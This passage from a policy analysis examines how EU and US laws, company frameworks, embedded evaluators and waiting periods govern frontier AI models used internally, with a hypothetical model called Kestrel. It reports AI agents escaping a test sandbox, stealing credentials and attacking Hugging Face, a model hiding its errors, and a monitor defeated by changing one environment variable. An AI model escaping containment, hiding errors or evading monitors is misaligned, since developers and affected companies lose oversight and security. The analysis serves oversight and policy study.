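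Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets this as covering planning, pretraining and later training, but not the company's internal use of the model afterwards. On that reading, the exemption would protect the company while it trains Kestrel, but not once Kestrel is writing training code for another model, even if the company considers both research.

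How the exemption applies to testing is less clear. Under the text on ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, testing "in real world conditions" is not exempt. OpenAI meant its ExploitGym test to stay in a sandbox, but the agents got out. If this happened in Europe, the developer would argue that it had planned a laboratory test and so kept the exemption. Accepting that argument would give the most protection to a developer that didn't know its containment had failed.

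### The Code of Practice

Developers can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the duties on general-purpose models. Pistillo points out that the code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. A developer that signs the code must assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report that includes a description of how the developer has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

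Kwon and Casper find that a developer must write a Model Report only once it places the model on the market. For internal models, they expect regulators to see mainly the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. This is in tension with their view of the Act's scope. If building Kestrel into a system counts as placing it on the market, the company should have to write a Model Report for Kestrel too. Otherwise, it is hard to see why the code would apply to Kestrel at all.

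The AI Office might still learn something about Kestrel from the report on the company's next public model. That report must describe in broad terms how the company plans to develop the public model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. But it would not have to include Kestrel's test results, and it would arrive only after Kestrel had done much of its work.

The code also leaves important judgements to the developer, which defines its own levels of risk and updates its report when it has reason to think a change has "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety. Giving a model access to new tools can be such a change, but a developer that adds one tool a week could decide each time that the addition was too small to require an update.

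### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, explicitly mentions internal use. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Kestrel's developer is therefore covered, wherever it keeps its servers.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control.

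The company must publish a framework explaining how it manages these risks, and the framework must cover internal use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), in an early guide to the law, highlighted the requirement to address the risk that a model will get around internal oversight. The company must also review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

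Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send a summary of its assessments of internal-use risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators replaced this with confidential summaries, and Sidley's copy of the bill shows that they also exempted the summaries from public records requests. The company also doesn't have to publish a transparency report on Kestrel if it never releases the model, so the public may never learn that Kestrel exists.

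SB 53 does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper observe that it could refer to the number of users, the length of time, the degree of integration or how much the company relies on the results. Suppose ten researchers try Kestrel in January and the number doubles every month. By July there are 640 users, but nobody decided on any particular day to start using it extensively. Measures of reliance and quantity could also give different answers, because a model that uses 2% of the company's computing power might write most of the company's training code.

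More than a thousand agents were running during the Hugging Face incident, but only a few OpenAI staff used the research model involved, mostly for training and testing. A company in OpenAI's position could therefore argue that its use of the model was not extensive.

SB 53 might not have required a report on that incident. According to the analysis for the California Assembly, legislators narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause harm, and loss of control now counts only if it causes death or injury. The agents stole credentials and data but did not hurt anyone. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category excludes deception in evaluations designed to provoke it. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, so the exclusion might not have applied, but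 the developer would still have had to judge whether the agents' behaviour counted as deception and how much it raised the risk.

Even when a company must report an incident, the law does little to ensure that anyone can find out what happened. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. A company trying to stop runaway agents has good reason to wipe and rebuild servers, as OpenAI did in early July, but doing so may destroy useful evidence.

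The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Kestrel's developer takes in $1 million in revenue in less than an hour.

### How California is carrying out the law

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 writers on putting SB 53 into practice. The report defends the law's basic approach, arguing that AI changes so fast that strict rules may soon be useless, but that waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, and government bodies check what the companies report.

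According to the paper, California still has to make several basic choices, including which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. The level of detail could matter a great deal for Kestrel. A company might write that it "regularly reviews significant internal uses", which would commit it to almost nothing, or that it will complete an assessment before more than 50 agents can launch training runs. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so a precise framework could supply the definition of extensive use that the law lacks, although the company would choose the threshold itself.

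Kwon and Casper had concluded in January that SB 53 has no independent way to verify what companies report. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues are more optimistic about the law, but their recommendations partly support this criticism. They think California needs to build its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The law may be a reasonable first step, but for now the state has to trust much of what companies tell it about internal use.

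In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office sued OpenAI, alleging that it had not properly secured and monitored its tests that summer, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Bonta said that OpenAI had since acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models reached outside networks. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence that would not appear in a quarterly summary, but it is usually filed after the harm has occurred.

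### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely resembles SB 53. According to Kwon and Casper, its duties on internal use are nearly identical to SB 53's, including the quarterly summaries, and it also leaves the word "extensively" undefined. New York gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report most incidents, but has no equivalent of California's protections for employees who report concerns.

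The main addition is a register of large developers, who must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The state therefore learns which companies to watch, but not which models they have. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it would not cover Kestrel until someone in the company's New York office began to use the model.

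Illinois's law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires more checking. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could ask to see the assessment behind a summary, or compare a company's stated limits on Kestrel with the permissions its agents actually have. How useful the audits are for internal deployment will depend on whether auditors can inspect the internal systems or only the paperwork about them.

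New York may soon follow. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal that would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and give regulators more power to examine how companies develop models. The proposal could also limit the computing power companies use. With a rule that covered development, the state would no longer have to wait until Kestrel was used extensively.

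### Federal policy

The federal government's main policy depends on release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Kestrel has no release date, so this access period never begins. The policy could give a company a small extra reason to keep a model in-house.

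In practice, the government has been less hands-off than "voluntary" suggests. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. But withdrawing a model from customers does not by itself stop the developer from using it. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had announced its evaluation framework but decided not to publish it, so outsiders can't check whether the government's evaluations consider internal use.

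Several bills would go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models for dangers such as scheming and loss of control. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights. The bill would cover anyone who develops such a model for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and Kwon and Casper think this arguably includes a model used only for internal research.

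The bill would be hard to enforce. It would bar a developer that hadn't complied from deploying its model, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. The ban would seriously threaten a company about to launch a product, but wouldn't affect one that meant to keep Kestrel to itself. The department also can't ask for Kestrel's weights unless it knows the model exists, which it would have to learn from an employee or after an accident.

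Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. This duty suits internal models well because it depends on how powerful a system is. OpenAI needed until 29 July to find and stop the last copy of the models involved, although it controlled all of them. But the bill excludes structured testing from some of its reporting duties. The exclusion makes sense for a test that goes as planned, since tests are often meant to provoke bad behaviour, but it would be a serious omission if it also covered a test whose agents escaped.

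Two other proposals would ban certain kinds of AI whether or not anyone releases them. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. Khanna's ban might cover Kestrel, depending on whether a model counts as improving itself when people still choose the experiments.

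The table compares how the main laws and policies would apply to Kestrel.

| Law or policy | What would bring Kestrel in | What the company would owe | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Use of Kestrel or its output in the EU, on Pistillo's reading | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The Commission's AI Office |
| California SB 53 | The model's training compute and the company's revenue | A framework, an assessment before extensive use, regular summaries and incident reports | State officials, mostly from the company's own account |
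| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Development or use partly in New York | Much the same as in California, plus registration | State officials, mostly from the company's own account |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company's status as a large frontier developer | An annual audit from 2028 | Independent auditors |
| June 2026 executive order | A planned release | Nothing while Kestrel stays internal | Nobody |
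| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Use in interstate or foreign commerce | Code, data and weights on request | The Department of Energy, if it knows about Kestrel |

### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper reviewed the European and American laws and bills of 2025 and found three gaps in how the legislation treats internal deployment. Its scope is unclear, its checks come at fixed times although internal systems keep changing, and regulators lack information about what developers are running. Lawmakers have since done the most to address the missing information and the least to clarify the scope.

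New York's register helps regulators find the companies, and the Illinois audits could help them find the models. California's governor has signed two laws that prepare for independent checks. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 as a state register of AI auditors. These laws help to create a profession of auditors, which any audit requirement will need. But developers can still choose not to hire an auditor to examine their internal models until a law requires it.

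Audits may also start too late. Illinois will not require them until 2028, and the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. If that forecast is even roughly right, the first auditors will examine companies where internal models already do much of the research.

A summary every three months is better than a single assessment before release, but internal models can change daily. California and New York let the developer decide which changes are large enough to require new disclosures. Suppose Kestrel's developer reports only changes that make the model at least 5% more capable. Twenty changes of 2% each would make it almost 50% more capable without triggering a report. Kwon and Casper suggest additional checks when a model shows a dangerous ability or takes on a new kind of task, or continuous records that an inspector could examine. An annual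 audit would be too slow on its own, since a company that builds a new model every three months could use and replace several between audits.

New York's law takes the word "extensively" from California's without defining it, and nobody has yet tested the AI Act's scope in court. Kwon and Casper describe two ways to set a law's scope. The law could apply when a model does work that its developer depends on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. This would cover Kestrel, but regulators would have to rely on the company to tell them when a model met one of these conditions. Or the law could apply once a model has used a certain amount of computing power in operation. That would be easier to check, but it could cover a harmless model that answers millions of help-desk questions and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly.

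California may try to close all three gaps. In November, state officials recommended independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, along with powers to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. Legislators introduced similar bills on 7 December. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

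One bill introduced that day, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would apply to the five fastest-moving developers. According to Focal News, they would have to publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, including how much computing power goes to safety and how much to making models more capable. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The state would limit the share of computing power a company can use for recursive self-improvement and make the company wait before using a new model to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limit and the waiting period every quarter.

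These rules would apply to Kestrel because of the work it does, so the company could not avoid them by keeping Kestrel in-house or by arguing that its use was not extensive. Someone would still have to decide which work counts as self-improvement. An agent that designs a new training method clearly contributes to it, but one that repairs the cluster's scheduling software also speeds up the next model's development. If the state counts only the first kind of work, a company could shift computing power to the second. If it counts both, the cap would cover much of what a frontier developer does.

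## Risk assessments, reporting and evaluators inside the company

Under current laws, officials learn about a developer's internal use of AI mostly from the developer. Several proposals would give outsiders more information while leaving the company free to continue that use. They range from documents the company writes about itself to independent evaluators working in its offices.

### The companies' own rules

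The leading developers each publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the precautions it will take if a model has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists AI self-improvement as one of these abilities. If a model reaches the "High" level, meaning it is roughly as useful to each researcher as a mid-career engineer, OpenAI must tighten its security. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

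Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. When a model reaches the framework's AI research thresholds, the company now reviews a structured argument that the risk is acceptable before deploying the model internally at large scale. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on risk reports, which the company publishes every few months and which cover models its staff may already be using.

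Google DeepMind's rule comes closest to requiring a check before internal deployment, but its term "large-scale" is as vague as California's "extensively", and the company judges its own argument. A rule tied to deployment also does little about a model that is still in training and testing, as the OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was.

None of the three companies firmly commits to outside testing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they use external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it does so "when available and feasible", according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

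### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page report rates four kinds of danger, none above "low". The company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests. It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological requests, which shows that a company's report on itself can include unfavorable findings.

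Anthropic was less frank in the report about acceleration. The public version put the speed-up below two, although the estimate was less certain in the private version and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases accurately describe 1.97, but Anthropic's own safety threshold is two, and "roughly two" would have placed the company at that threshold instead of below it.

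Readers of the public version could not have noticed this. METR could correct the impression only because Anthropic had shared the private version. Its review appeared on 5 November, twelve weeks after the report. If a company builds a new model every three months, a correction that slow arrives at about the same time as the next model. The understatement doesn't seem to have hidden an immediate danger, since METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

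METR had also found fault with the February report, which rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR agreed with the rating but said it probably would have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the argument didn't account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

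A few experts can complete a review like this in days or weeks, because they only have to read a report. These reviews mostly catch errors of reasoning and presentation. A reviewer who sees only the report can't tell whether a monitor works as the company describes. The company may also not be required to seek a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the power to elect most of the board, could have requested a review of the August report, but thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

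### Assessments before the work starts

In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require assessments earlier. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details and supports them. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. The assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also test frontier models.

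Before training begins there is no model to test, so the company can assess only its preparations, such as how well it has isolated its sandboxes, what its monitors read and who answers an alert at night. This would still be useful. If OpenAI had been required to describe its preparations before it trained agents to hack without filters, someone might have asked why so many research workloads shared one login. By the time the company deploys the model internally, it can test the model and list the permissions the model will have.

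Risk assessments mainly take staff time, but they also cause delay if the work has to wait for them. Suppose a company starts a new model every three months and each assessment holds up its work for a week. Two assessments per model would take two weeks out of thirteen, or about 15% of its time. The company could avoid much of this delay by assessing its preparations while the previous model was still in training.

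A developer could weaken the rule by deciding what counts as a new model. As under the EU's Code of Practice, a series of small changes might never require a fresh assessment. The company also writes the assessment itself and faces the same temptations that Anthropic did in August.

### Incident reports

Amodei's proposal would require companies to publicly disclose serious incidents that they attribute to a model. Anthropic (2026) had already called on governments in June to require regular disclosure of test results, risks and incidents. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's plan would give developers 15 days to report serious security incidents to a government agency, and developers could face civil penalties for false statements.

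Reporting an incident is a small burden on a company compared with the incident itself, and it can warn other companies whose systems may have the same weakness. Tests escaped containment at OpenAI and Anthropic, and reportedly at Meta too. Charnock and colleagues recount an August report that one of Meta's models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test and compromised another company's systems.

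A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives it no reason to look for incidents. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in late May, but the company did not connect them to an attack until 20 July. A duty to report only serious incidents would also miss the most useful warning, which was the agents' message board in May and June. It had not yet harmed anyone, and an official who learned of it then could have asked what OpenAI was doing about it.

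US aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report near misses and their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar scheme for AI could cover cases where an agent found a way out of a sandbox but didn't use it.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company has left out of its reports, but their legal protection is incomplete. SB 53's specific protections apply to staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a training team who sees an agent bypass a monitor may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law applies to any employee, but it mostly protects reports of lawbreaking, and much risky internal use is legal. Anthropic's June plan includes federal whistleblower protections.

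Companies can also discourage criticism through contracts. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it and warned that they could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken any back.

Some employees resign and speak publicly. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic and warned that frontier developers were racing to build systems they might lose control of. Such a warning reveals an insider's worry, but the insider usually can't publish the documents that would show whether it is justified. A protected channel to an official who can demand those documents would be more useful.

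Protecting whistleblowers places little burden on an honest company. But it works only if someone sees the problem, understands it and is willing to risk their career to report it. As agents do more of the research, fewer people may see what happens.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor with roughly an employee's access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Most outside evaluators have tested models remotely, by sending prompts and studying the answers. They can learn what a model can do this way, but little about its permissions inside the company or whether anyone reads the alerts it triggers.

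In the first trial of this extra access, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start, made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, and the monitors then became much less likely to examine it. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR considered the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. No remote test of the model could have found it, because the flaw was in the software around the model.

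METR and Redwood Research had less access at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They could not run the model that had done most of the damage or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An evaluator already working at the company might have settled the terms of access and learned the systems before the attack.

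Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to begin with three areas:

- **Monitoring of internal agents:** whether monitors cover the agents that matter, flag harmful behaviour reliably and lead staff to act.
- **Security controls and permissions:** what the agents can reach, and whether they can get round the restrictions.
- **Model alignment:** whether a model deceives people or games its training at any stage, and whether current methods are likely to work on stronger models.

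OpenAI had trouble in all three areas before the attack on Hugging Face.

The paper also sets out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle in advance.

| Question | Main options | What the paper recommends |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring, permissions, alignment or other areas | At least those three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All of them, with the access of internal risk staff or senior alignment researchers |
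| How long does the work last? | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | Both sides agree all of these beforehand |
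| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed public report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or the government | An accountable senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government if others fail to act |

Continuous work makes sense because internal systems change so often. An evaluator who approved the monitoring in March would know little about an agent that received new permissions in April. The quarterly reports would come as often as the summaries SB 53 requires, but they would be public and written by someone other than the company. Charnock and colleagues also propose that the developer publish a reply saying which recommendations it will adopt, and that it tell the evaluators why if it refuses a request for information.

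### What has begun

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with Hugging Face.

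Six people are a big improvement on one person for three weeks. But Anthropic has about 30,000 agents, or 5,000 for each of the six. They can't watch that many themselves, so they will have to check samples and test the monitoring system.

Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Amodei describes the accord as advocating steps similar to Anthropic's. As Anthropic summarises the pledge, however, a company could arguably keep it by hiring a firm to test its models remotely. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would go further and require developers to embed outside evaluators. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the Act.

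A legal requirement to embed evaluators would also remove a disadvantage of volunteering. Evaluators may discover something embarrassing or unlawful, and a court could order them to hand over their records. A US court once made the bank Capital One produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. While embedding is voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by keeping evaluators out.

### Dependence on the host company

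Anthropic's criteria for independence are that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator working inside a developer still depends on it in some ways, because the developer chooses who comes in and can decide not to invite them back. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information during METR's work on acceleration.

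Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that if AI companies choose the evaluators, control what they see and are free to ignore their findings, the result looks much like an internal compliance department.

The partnership with Accenture raises a different concern, because Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI. This work gives it useful knowledge of how customers use models, but may also make it reluctant to publish findings that would discourage those customers from adopting AI. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

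One remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. Anthropic's June plan includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that developers can't pick the most lenient one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. The company aims to have a more detailed proposal by 15 December 2026. Until a system like this exists, the best protection may be to have several evaluators with different funders, so that readers can compare their findings.

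### Trade secrets and leaks

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In private, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies worried that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators could take what they had learned to a rival.

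Anthropic's terms have since improved on paper. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let the company veto the whole review. Under the October terms, Anthropic has no veto and can require redactions only in agreed categories, although it decides what falls into those categories.

The formal terms are a poor guide to how much a company will remove. Anthropic used neither its veto nor its power to redact on the misalignment review, but it redacted most of the best evidence from METR's assessment of acceleration. The subject probably explains the difference. Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only the risk report, whereas METR's assessment used internal data that might show competitors how to speed up their research. If so, evaluators may be able to publish much more about monitoring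 and permissions than about research speed. A detailed description of a monitor's weaknesses could still help an attacker, so evaluators might have to wait to publish it until the company had fixed them.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that publishing the evidence matters more than publishing a verdict. Cotra says companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, so evaluators should investigate the important questions and share as much of the data as they can. Scientists could then form their own view, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly evaluators. METR conceded that its redacted assessment left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

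Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to redact and have the evaluator state whether a redaction affects the conclusions. Someone would still have to settle disputes over redactions, since Reuters found that the information companies guard most closely can overlap with the information needed to judge risk. An independent referee could read the disputed passage in private, as judges do when a party to a lawsuit claims a document is privileged.

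Leaks are a real danger. According to METR (2026), attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers tried to reach METR's internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but considered both incidents near misses. The incidents partly support embedding evaluators in the company, because evaluators who work on company computers in company offices don't have to take the most sensitive data away.

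Evaluators who work inside the company can still leave with what they remember. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting them and making them wait before they join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. A developer's own researchers can often move straight to a rival, so evaluators under such a rule might pose less risk than those researchers do.

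Other precautions could make the evaluation worse. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having their employees watch evaluators at work. Charnock and colleagues point out that staff may tell a visiting evaluator things they haven't told management, but are less likely to do so with a colleague in the room. Their paper also mentions clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings appear, which a developer with something to hide would be most likely to use.

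### Too few qualified people

An embedded evaluator has to understand frontier models, security and the ways tests go wrong, such as when a model behaves well only because it is being tested. Few organisations have such people, and those that do may have to take them away from research or testing models before release. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, adds that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

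The main constraint may be a shortage of trained evaluators rather than money. The $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest comes to $400 million a year. If an evaluator cost $1 million a year, that would pay for 400, far more than the six from METR. Training them will take longer than finding the money. To prevent leaks, the companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would make the shortage worse.

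Because evaluators are scarce, it makes sense to use them where they add most. A few specialists could focus on the permissions and monitoring of the agents that help build new models, and leave ordinary office tools to the company's own staff.

### No power to act

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks. Hill considers the two fundamentally different because embedded evaluators can only investigate and report, while examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers. In extreme cases, regulators can close the bank. Hill notes that bank examiners have failed to prevent major collapses despite their greater powers, and that critics have often accused them of being too close to the banks.

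Albert Ziegler, who leads AI at the security company XBOW and tests unreleased models for several developers, accepts that evaluators have no veto. Ziegler thinks they can still force a company to make an informed decision, because it can no longer claim that it didn't know. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing won't change companies' behaviour unless rules also require them to fix what the testers find.

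Other people can act on published findings. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, and an evaluator inside the company is well placed to notice when this happens. A board can question managers, and customers can switch to another developer. Five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic announced that it had met its acceleration threshold. It gave its own expectations as the reason, so METR's influence is unclear.

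All of this takes time. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's servers four days after testing resumed, so a quarterly report would have come far too late. An evaluator who spotted the new message board on its first day would still have had to persuade OpenAI's staff to stop the test, and they had already decided once not to.

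## Waiting periods, release-first rules and powers to block

An evaluator can tell a company that a new model looks dangerous, but the company decides what happens next. Several proposals would restrict that decision. A company might have to wait before using a new model for research, release the model first, use less of its computing power for research, or stop when the government orders it to.

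Supporters call this "pacing the frontier". The name comes from an open letter that more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed in July 2026, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *How to pace the US frontier*. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that the phrase has no settled meaning, so supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver.

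### How a waiting period works

A waiting period delays the use of a new model to speed up research on the next one. Amodei proposes a law that would bar developers, for an initial 60 to 90 days, from using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could then extend the wait substantially. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

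Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company calls this an experiment and that its safety and security staff can use the model in the meantime. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and links the short period to pressure from investors. A company that waits alone also loses ground to rivals, so even a sincere supporter of a longer wait might first want a law requiring it.

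A law would have to settle details that a voluntary promise can leave vague, and *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests some. Before using a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) for anything beyond safety testing, the company would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint) of its exact weights and then wait. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some faults, such as those that appear only when many agents work together or on long tasks, take longer to find in more capable models.

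Suppose the developer of Kestrel, the internal model imagined earlier, finishes training it on 1 March 2027 and files its hash that day. The safety team tests Kestrel while older models continue to write training code. On 11 March the team finds that Kestrel sometimes hides its errors, so the company trains a corrected version and files a new hash the same day. The table shows when each version could first help with research. The last row assumes the company decides to release Kestrel and needs until 1 April to prepare.

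| Rule | Original version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 15 March | 25 March |
| 60-day wait | 30 April | 10 May |
| 90-day wait | 30 May | 9 June |
| 90 days of public release | 30 June | 30 June |

Under the first three rules, the corrected version loses ten days because its wait starts over. This gives the company a reason to leave a small fault unfixed, particularly near the end of a 90-day wait. A rule could count the time the previous version had already waited, but someone would then have to judge whether the two versions were similar enough. In an emergency, annawang would let the auditor clear one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already doing damage.

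A waiting period would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was still training and testing the agents involved, and both Amodei's rule and annawang's allow testing from the first day. The wait limits what a flawed model can pass on to its successor, but a developer still has to contain the model while testing it.

### How much time the waits would buy

Research does not stop during a waiting period, because staff can keep using the previous model. The time a company loses depends on how much better the new model is:

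delay per model = wait × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)

A fixed waiting period delays research more when progress is fast. If a new model doubles the speed of research, waiting 60 days to use it delays research by 30 days. If the model makes research only 20% faster, the same wait delays it by 10 days. These figures assume that each model takes longer to build than the wait lasts. If models arrive faster than that, researchers fall two or three models behind and lose more time.

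The AI Futures Project has a model of how AI progress might accelerate, and two groups have used it to estimate the total delay.

| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
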